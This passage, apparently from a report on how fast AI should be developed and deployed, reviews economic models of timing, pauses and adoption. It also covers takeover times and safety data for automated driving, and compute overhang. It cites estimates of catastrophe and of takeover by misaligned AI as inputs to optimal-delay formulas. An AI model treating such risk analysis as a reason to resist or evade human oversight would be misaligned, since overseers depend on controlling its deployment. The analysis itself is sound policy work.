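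Suppose a company plans ten upgrades (the figures are invented). Each upgrade adds 0.02 to H, and each month of operation adds 0.005. At one upgrade a month, H is 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe is 22 percent. At one upgrade every three months, H is 0.35 and the chance is 30 percent. The slower schedule is more dangerous unless people use the extra time to reduce the risk. If safety research in those months halved both kinds of risk, the chance of catastrophe on the slower schedule would fall to 16 percent.

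Stopping doesn't remove state risk either. A halt after five upgrades would avoid 0.10 of step risk, but the existing model would add as much state risk over 20 months unless its owners switched it off or made it safer.

### When moving faster lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this reasoning to technology as a whole. They start with a hazard rate δ(A), the chance per period of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, which depends only on the level of technology A. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total risk:

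X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling Ȧ at a given level of technology halves the time spent at that level, and so halves the risk endured there.

If advanced technology eventually makes the world safe enough, reaching that point sooner lowers total risk, even if the hazard rate rises for a while on the way. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. Permanent stagnation would not prevent catastrophe in this model, because any constant hazard, however small, eventually leads to one.

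Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the world to become safer. In their second model, each new technology is more dangerous than the last, but people can give up some consumption for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on protection. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth brings the safer period sooner. The argument holds only if the government responds sensibly to danger, though the government doesn't have to care much about the distant future.

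The result depends on the strong assumption that protection arrives along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a counterexample themselves. Let the hazard rate be A times x, where A is the level of technology and x falls with time t as (1 + t)^(−2), because safety policies and tools improve at a rate that faster technology can't change. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Laws and public understanding of AI seem closer to this counterexample, since a legislature doesn't work three times as fast when models improve three times as fast.

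Speed has less effect on step risk. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only skipping some of them would lower it. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

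This is a good argument against treating stagnation as safe, but a weak one for speeding up AI in particular. The main result is about accelerating all technology together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good. The time scale also fits AI poorly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who discuss AI risk mostly have the next 20 to 100 in mind. Over a few years, it matters more whether protection keeps up with the risks than where technology eventually leads.

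### Waiting for news of a disaster

A safer path may also mean giving up benefits, so the decision depends on more than total risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but people become more confident that it isn't as time passes without one.

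In their model, each sector of the economy should switch to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the sector's immediate gain. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive if so (λ), and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η). The bracket contains the present value of the old output the sector would lose and the net damage it would suffer from then on. δ is the damage per unit of quality, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

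The best path is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it would do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched by then cannot go back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

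A better technology therefore calls for more patience, partly because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total value, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. Both effects come from the term ρ − g_N. With a discount rate of 4 percent, this term is 1.4 percentage points for the slower technology and 0.2 for the faster one. The same yearly damage, if it grows with the technology, therefore has seven times the present value in the faster case.

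The result depends on the discount rate. At 4 percent, the formula above implies that a sector whose damage would be three times its output should switch after about 35 years at the slower growth rate and 48 at the faster one. At 6 percent, the order reverses, with the switch after about 25 years at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up the best adoption path in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Better technology can therefore call for slower adoption, but this needs to be checked case by case.

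A more robust result is that a firm that bears only part of the damage switches too early, because it uses the same condition with a smaller δ. The speed at which firms choose to adopt AI is therefore poor evidence of how fast they should adopt it. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order if adopters would lose little in the sectors that could harm the public most. For example, spreading disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use at a different rate in each sector, or temporarily banning the new technology in the most harmful sectors.

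Waiting is attractive in this model largely because news about the disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

### Learning about harm through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover it.

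There are two periods. In each, society chooses how widely to use AI, from 0 to 1, and gains b times that amount. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also costs d times that amount, where d is larger than b. If it is harmful and society uses an amount x in the first period, people find out with probability x. If they find nothing, their estimate of the chance of harm falls to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

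If society can undo its decision, it should start with either full use or none. Full use reveals everything, so in the second period people stop if AI is harmful and carry on if it isn't. With δ now standing for how much the second period counts relative to the first, the expected value of full use is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. Without learning, AI would be worth using only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. With learning, the limit rises to about 39 percent, because people accept an expected loss at first in return for the information. (The formula for this limit in the 2024 draft has a minus sign where the payoff requires a plus, and gives 61 percent.)

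If society can't reverse its first decision, people still learn from using the technology, but whatever they have adopted stays in place even if it proves harmful. The table gives the best level of use in the first period, calculated from Gans's payoffs with the same numbers. The last column replaces learning through use with laboratory tests that detect half of all harmful technologies.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
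|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |

At a 28 percent chance of harm, AI doesn't look worth adopting to someone who expects to learn nothing. But it is worth adopting widely if people can learn from using it and reverse their decision, and moderately if they can learn but can't reverse it. At 20 percent, the way people learn determines whether they should adopt most of it now or wait before adopting any.

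The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers in chemistry, but it can't easily test what happens to a school system when every pupil has the chatbot. Small trials also mostly miss rare failures, which is another reason for wider use.

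The model is much less suitable for catastrophes. Gans had in mind harms like those of earlier information technology, and his planner always reaches the second period and can then act on what was learned in the first. If using the system in the first period could destroy a power grid or kill many people, those lessons would come too late. His result also assumes that harm becomes visible in proportion to use. Drift can break that connection, because the people who would notice the harm may watch less carefully as they use the system more.

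### Delay and the people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when the arrival of superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He leaves out future generations and counts the years of life that existing people can expect, sometimes adjusted for quality.

He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch that would kill everyone with probability p raises average life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 percent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

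A patient might also postpone the operation until a safer method exists, an option that a choice between now and never leaves out. Bostrom therefore next lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. The best delay is then

t* = (1/r) ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the logarithm is negative. The chance of catastrophe if people launched today is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The idea is to keep waiting as long as the next year's safety progress saves more expected life than people lose by dying before the launch. The formula gives these delays:

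| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are best when progress is moderately slow. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths. Other adjustments move the dates without changing this pattern. Discounting future years at 3 percent, for example, raises the 9.4 years to about 11.

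If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 percent.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Once the dangerous system exists, researchers no longer have to work only with weaker ones. They can examine it directly, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

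A fixed launch date is also worse than a plan that responds to evidence. In another version of the model, people test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by a further fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r. The tests can barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they can identify very risky systems. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

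"Swift to harbor" is good advice only if developers will actually pause once they reach the capability. Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and ordinary research would reduce it by 10 percent a year (again, the figures are invented). Reaching the capability in five years leaves a risk of about 30 percent. Reaching it immediately leaves a risk of 10 percent if developers then pause for a year that removes four-fifths of the risk, but the full 50 percent if they launch without pausing. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to secret or military projects, build up an overhang or never end.

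In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. "Accelerationist" fits the first half of the plan better than the second. The more important objection is that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future people. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had also meant to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already so long. In another discussion of the paper, he told critics that concern for existing people may be one component of a more plausible view.

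Binder's model weighs the launch against background dangers to humanity instead of against individual deaths, and it favours a much longer wait. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and the AI risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Maximising humanity's chance of survival then means waiting about 38 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. For the same technology, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of 9.4 years and a risk of 19 percent. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and feared that selfish people would accept more.

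### A trial that can itself cause lock-in

When these models include irreversibility, they treat it as a fixed property of the technology. They leave out drift, in which a change that was easy to reverse when a trial began can become hard to reverse before the trial ends. A small example with invented numbers shows how drift could be included.

A company has an agent with a 10 percent chance of some hidden harm. Giving a harmful agent to everyone would cost 100 units. If the harm exists, a year's trial with a limited number of users would reveal it half the time, and the company would withdraw the agent. On average, the trial therefore saves

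0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units.

During the trial, other people lose 2 units of benefits while they wait. There is also a 2 percent chance that drift during the year ends in lock-in, because staff have forgotten how to do the work or other systems have come to depend on the agent. If lock-in is also a loss of 100 units, this adds 2 to the expected loss. The trial avoids a loss of 5 units and adds a loss of 4, so it is worth running.

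Suppose the year passes and nobody finds anything. The chance of hidden harm is now

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) = 5.3 percent.

A second year would cost 4 units and save only about 2.6, so the company should end the trial. It should then release the agent if the benefits exceed the remaining expected loss of 5.3 units, and otherwise drop it. At a 4 percent chance of lock-in, even the first year would cost 6 units and save only 5.

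| Change to the example | First year saves | First year costs | Years worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of lock-in is 4% | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of lock-in is 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Trial reveals harm 30% of the time | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chance of hidden harm is 20% | 10 | 4 | 2 |

When estimating the harm from lock-in, the company should count only the lock-in that the trial adds. If immediate full release would make people just as dependent, dependence is no reason to skip the trial.

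The best pace also depends on why lock-in is bad. The example treats the loss of control as bad in itself, which makes sense if the agent will keep changing and could become harmful later. Someone who thinks lock-in matters only if the agent already has the hidden harm would multiply the 2 percent by the 10 percent. The expected loss from lock-in in the first year would then be 0.2 units instead of 2, and the trial would be worth running for two years. Much of the dispute between people who fear drift and people who want more time to learn is about which calculation is right.

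Learning and drift may also rise together. If the company admitted more users, it might find the harm 75 percent of the time but double the chance of lock-in to 4 percent. The first year would then save 7.5 units and lose at most 6, which is slightly better than the small trial. If the chance of lock-in were 6 percent, admitting more users would be worse than the small trial. Gans's case for wider use therefore holds only while extra users increase the benefit from learning more than the expected loss from lock-in.

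### Inputs that nobody has measured

A company can estimate some of these numbers. It can ask waiting customers what they lose from the delay, and plant known faults in a trial to see how many of them are found. The chance that a trial will reveal an unknown kind of harm is much harder to estimate, because people can plant only faults they have thought of. Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly chance of lock-in. A company can count the staff who can still do the work by hand, but nobody has watched enough organisations lose control of an AI system to turn that count into a probability.

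Bostrom's calculation depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which Gan notes nobody has measured. Gan's own scenario limits both monthly danger and delay, and uses judgments by the AI Futures Project in place of measurements. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. A company that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to meet the danger limit. The delay limit allows 30 months for everything, including development. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits.

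Estimates of the danger vary just as much. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for a takeoff at full speed, a forecasting group's 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Using them as the starting risk in Bostrom's formula, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, gives a delay of 13 years for 75 percent, about 3 years for 25 percent, and none for 10 percent.

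Some inputs are value judgments that better data wouldn't settle. They include the weight given to future generations, how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich, and, in part, the discount rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if extra wealth loses its value quickly, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. If it loses value slowly, the planner should tolerate far more risk, and even more when growth is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman write that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values of their parameters.

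Someone choosing a pace can still use the models to find where the decision changes. In the trial example, the first year is worth running if the chance of lock-in is below 3 percent. A manager who can't tell whether the chance is 2 or 4 percent doesn't know whether to run the trial, but may be able to lower the chance, for instance by keeping some staff in practice or paying for a contract that is easy to leave. If the chance would otherwise be 4 percent, lowering it to 2 percent turns a trial that loses 1 unit into one that gains 1. Since the manager could instead skip the trial and lose nothing, the precaution is worth up to 1 unit.

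## Choosing between many small steps and one large step

Change can happen at the same average pace in small steps or large ones, as when a company gives its agent a little more freedom every week or a lot more once a year. Small steps are usually better, because each mistake does less damage and people can stop after any of them. But the stage between two safe arrangements is sometimes more dangerous than either, and moving through it slowly prolongs the danger. A delay can also let part of a technology advance without being used, which makes the next step larger.

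### The levels of automated driving

Automated driving is the best-documented case of a dangerous middle stage. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts it into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to correct the car at any moment |
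| 3 | Drives and watches the road in some conditions | May do something else, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends that AI agents gain autonomy in steps. An agent would start by assisting people, then work under supervision, and gain more autonomy as it proved reliable. The paper compares this to the evolution of automated driving.

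However, *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for approval in Europe, quotes the SAE standard as stating that its levels imply no "order of deployment". The levels describe how the maker intends to divide responsibility between car and driver, so a very capable car is still at Level 2 if its maker requires a person to supervise it.

### How quickly drivers take over

At Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation, safety depends on a person who can resume control in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time between an alert or a hazard and the driver's first action, such as braking or steering.

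The average was 2.72 seconds, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 79 metres in that time. Averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so many of them probably took their time.

Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, or another 39 metres of travel. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, which is discouraging because months may pass between emergencies on real roads. Drivers who were supposed to be watching the road took 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 for those at higher levels of automation.

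These averages are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some drivers may take much longer than the mean and that collisions happen among these outliers. The studies also measured how soon drivers acted but not how well. According to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and ten seems adequate. To give ten seconds' notice at 65 miles an hour, a car must predict its own failure about 290 metres ahead.

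Real drivers may do worse than these participants. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and about 93 percent of the average times came from tests in which the car gave an alert. A Level 2 car that misreads a lane marking may not detect its mistake, and then it gives no alert. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7 percent reduction in take-over time. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both analyses suggest that drivers are slower when the car gives no alert.

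### Why Google's project skipped the middle

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, originally planned to sell a partly automated system for motorways. In 2013 it let employees use the system in their everyday driving. They had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were filming them. The videos showed people using their phones, putting on make-up and napping at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that these drivers had lost track of their surroundings and would have found it hard to take over. The project dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

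This was a small trial with no comparison group, but it fits what psychologists had already found about complacency. Some simple arithmetic shows why a better system may not solve the problem. If a car makes e dangerous mistakes per mile and its driver misses a share m of them, the crash rate is

c = e × m.

Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1 in 100, so there is a crash every 100,000 miles. The maker then improves the car until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver trusts it more and misses 1 in 10, so there is still a crash every 100,000 miles.

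If the maker then removed the driver, m would become 1 and the car would crash every 10,000 miles, ten times as often. So removing the driver is a large step whenever the maker does it, unless the driver has already become nearly useless. The maker can make this step safer by taking it only where the car makes very few mistakes.

Waymo did this by starting in limited areas. It still needed people to supervise the cars during testing, but it used trained employees instead of customers. Employees can lose concentration too. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee responsible for watching the road was looking at a phone.

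### Waymo's expansion city by city

Waymo expanded gradually after it removed the human driver. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's safety data. Phoenix accounted for 92 million of these, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for nearly 9 million. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and planned to add 20 more cities in 2026.

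Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent less frequent after adjusting for human crashes not reported to the police, and about 74 percent less frequent without that adjustment.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it publishes the crash and mileage data so that others can repeat them. The comparison leaves out motorways, and Waymo has not driven far enough to measure deaths separately. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune, doubts that anyone yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. His doubt is reasonable for crashes overall, because companies and human drivers report minor ones so differently,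 but it is less convincing for injuries on city streets, where the gap between Waymo and human drivers is very large.

Expanding one city at a time let Waymo check whether its safety record would carry over to new places. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its performance held up as it added airports and reached Atlanta, where the roads and traffic are different. But there is little evidence at first about rare harms in each new city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta up to June 2026, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have about a 15 percent chance of having none.

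People also still help Waymo's cars. In a confusing situation, a car can request information from a remote employee, but it does the driving itself, so nobody has to react within seconds. Stopping to wait for advice can cause harm, though. In a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators list stationary vehicles blocking emergency crews among the incidents missing from federal crash data.

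### Tesla's supervised cars and robotaxis

Tesla, by contrast, sold the middle stage to the public. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that can steer, change lanes and turn at junctions while the owner watches. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67 percent more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's third-quarter results. A camera checks whether drivers are paying attention. If they aren't, the car warns them, and it eventually stops if they don't respond.

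The middle stage has lasted much longer than Tesla predicted. The Next Web reports that in early 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was confident that owners in many US cities would be able to sleep in their cars by the end of that year. In April 2026 he postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the fourth quarter at the earliest. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October Tesla promised it for next year. A company that accepts a risky stage because it expects to leave soon should consider what happens if the stage lasts longer.

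Tesla's robotaxis have followed a path closer to Waymo's. Tesla launched the service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. On 3 September it introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. The same day, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of the car's safety certification, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

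In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's analysis of federal filings, Motorhead (2026) counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to the end of September and argues that crashes are rising faster than mileage. But 苏 reports that driverless mileage had grown about eightfold since the previous quarter. If the total was about 250,000 miles at the end of June, the rate fell from about 24 crashes per million miles to about 10. There are too few crashes to be confident in either trend.

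The filings also describe five robotaxi crashes in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue without help. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Remote driving brings back the problem of taking over control, now for someone outside the car.

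### Why the safety figures are hard to compare

According to The Next Web, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles for customers' cars using FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a difference of about eight times. The difference is only about 2.4 times when FSD is compared with Teslas that people drive manually with automatic safety features switched on. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 2.2 million miles for those cars.

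The senators' letter lists several reasons for the difference and for doubting Tesla's comparison further. Teslas are newer than the average car. For its own cars, Tesla counts collisions that set off an airbag, but its national average includes any collision in which a vehicle needed towing. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes a dangerous turn and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman dismissed the company's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery".

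Tesla replies that towing data are the closest match the government publishes, and that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct one. That comparison does avoid the difference in age. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas, depending on the type of road. It also states that the figures are not adjusted for traffic, weather or time of day, so part of the gap may exist because drivers switch FSD off in difficult conditions.

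Federal crash reports don't answer the question either. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three further fatal crashes in November and noted that the public records omit many details. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The number of crashes per mile rose only if people drove less than about 2.7 times as far with the systems on, and NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage.

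| | Waymo | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Who prevents crashes | The car | The car and its driver |
| Distance | 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | More than 10 billion miles |
| Main result | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes | 40–69% fewer major collisions |
| Compared with | Human drivers in the same areas | Manually driven Teslas with safety features |
| Roads | City streets, in five areas | All types |

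These figures therefore cannot show that one company's software is better than the other's, or that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla's data suggest it is safer. The case against the middle stage, supervised driving, is that a good safety record depends partly on the driver, so it can't show what would happen without a driver. Waymo's record is better evidence for deciding whether to remove the driver.

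### How a delay can store up a jump

A different objection to slow change applies to advanced AI. A model's ability depends on computing power, methods and data. A restriction may limit the use of these inputs without stopping their growth, creating an overhang of unused inputs.

Suppose a government freezes the size of the largest training run for two years while the world's supply of AI chips triples each year. Before the freeze, the largest run used 1 unit of computing power. Without the freeze, it would have used 3 units after a year and 9 after two. Under the freeze, developers stay at 1 unit and can then jump straight to 9, so nobody gets experience with a 3-unit system. If researchers also double each year what a unit can achieve, the jump is 36-fold.

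In 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, cited the build-up of spare computing power, known as overhang, as one reason to prefer AI that arrives early and then develops slowly. Supporters of this view favor a gradual takeoff partly because each generation of AI could help align the next. They expect takeoff to be more gradual if it begins before much overhang has built up. They also argue that an early start would leave fewer leading companies that have to agree to slow down, and they value time with powerful systems more than time spent waiting for them.

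Even the people who set out the case for an early takeoff in detail conceded that a later one looks safer if it is equally smooth, because it leaves as much time to respond and more time to prepare. They could therefore defend starting early only by arguing that waiting makes takeoff more sudden. A critic objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries may start early without getting the gradual change that was supposed to justify it.

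A small calculation shows when a pause is worthwhile despite overhang. Suppose a pause lasts p months, and a share f of normal progress builds up unused in the meantime. People gain p months with today's systems, but developers then skip f × p months of later progress. The pause is worth it if

value of a later month / value of a month now < 1/f.

If hardware and methods contribute equally to progress and only hardware keeps improving, f is one half. A six-month pause then gains six months now and loses three later, which is a net benefit unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. If the restrictions also cover chips and f falls to a tenth, the pause is a net loss only if a later month is worth more than ten times as much. This calculation leaves out any harm the sudden jump may do beyond the lost months.

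Most replies to the overhang argument change these numbers. Governments can limit chip production as well as training, and the fragile supply chain for chips may be easier to control than software. Safety research continues during a pause, so those months have some value too. Developers may also fail to catch up completely. They will order fewer chips if a pause reduces their income, and they may need several intermediate training runs to learn how to manage a much larger one.

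### What has happened to computing power since 2023

Supporters of an early start assumed developers could use up spare computing power before it became dangerous. But Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Successful AI products attracted much of the investment behind this growth. In January 2025 OpenAI itself announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion with its partners on data centres over four years.

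Early progress therefore helped to pay for more chips rather than just using up a fixed stock, which weakens the argument considerably. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit on research, which suggests that companies use most of what they have and that there may be little overhang today. But a freeze on training alone would now leave far more chips available for a sudden jump than the same freeze would have in 2023, so anyone who proposes one has a stronger reason to include chips in it.

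The prediction that agreement would become harder has held up better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best Western ones, so an agreement among Western companies alone would achieve less than it might have in 2023. Faster progress may have contributed to this by showing potential rivals what was possible.

### A rule for choosing the size of a step

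Before choosing, people should examine the stage between two steps. Small steps are better if they could leave the system at that stage for a year with little risk and go back if necessary. If the stage is safe only while someone pays close attention for hours with almost nothing happening, they should move through it quickly, after testing and within a narrow domain.

| Change | What keeps the middle stage safe | Better choice |
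|---|---|---|
| AI takes over cloud repairs, one type of incident at a time | Engineers can take back any type | Small steps |
| An agent drafts emails that an employee approves | An unsent email can wait | Small steps, while reviewers still catch errors |
| A car drives while its owner watches | Constant attention | A large step in a limited area |
| A coding agent asks about every command | Attention to hundreds of requests | An automatic check within one project |

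Cheng and colleagues use the example of an email agent, and their staged approach suits it well because a reviewer can take an hour over a difficult reply, whereas a driver has a few seconds to respond. The company still has to watch for approval fatigue.

A narrow domain needs a precise definition. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may act its operational design domain. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for laboratories in which AI plans and runs experiments, defines the domain as a set of conditions that must all hold, such as limits on temperature and pressure. It also requires the system to stay where it can still avoid crossing a limit. A reactor at 90 degrees with a limit of 100 is inside the domain, but it is already unsafe if it is heating too fast to be cooled in time. A driverless car would likewise have to stop safely before heavy snow or an unmapped road takes it outside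 the conditions it can handle.

The developer also has to test the system without the kind of supervision it is trying to avoid. It can use simulations and closed tracks, or let the software propose actions while a person drives. When a test on public roads is unavoidable, trained observers can work short shifts. If the system still makes too many mistakes to work alone in the easiest useful domain, people should keep doing the job. Once it can work alone there, the developer can expand in small steps, as Waymo did from city to city.

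A company can also create an overhang by waiting too long. Suppose it bans coding agents for two years while they improve, then gives every employee the latest one with broad permissions. The staff will have no experience with weaker agents, and nobody will know which controls work. The company would do better to spend those two years letting a few teams use agents on copies of its software, where it can undo any damage.

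## Setting waiting periods, thresholds and pauses

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted or proposed three kinds of rule for deciding, after each step, when the next may begin. A waiting period bars certain uses of a finished system for a fixed time. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that a developer may pass only after showing that stated safeguards work. A pause stops or postpones a developer's work.

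| Rule | What starts it | How long it lasts | What must be shown before it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Nothing | Anthropic |
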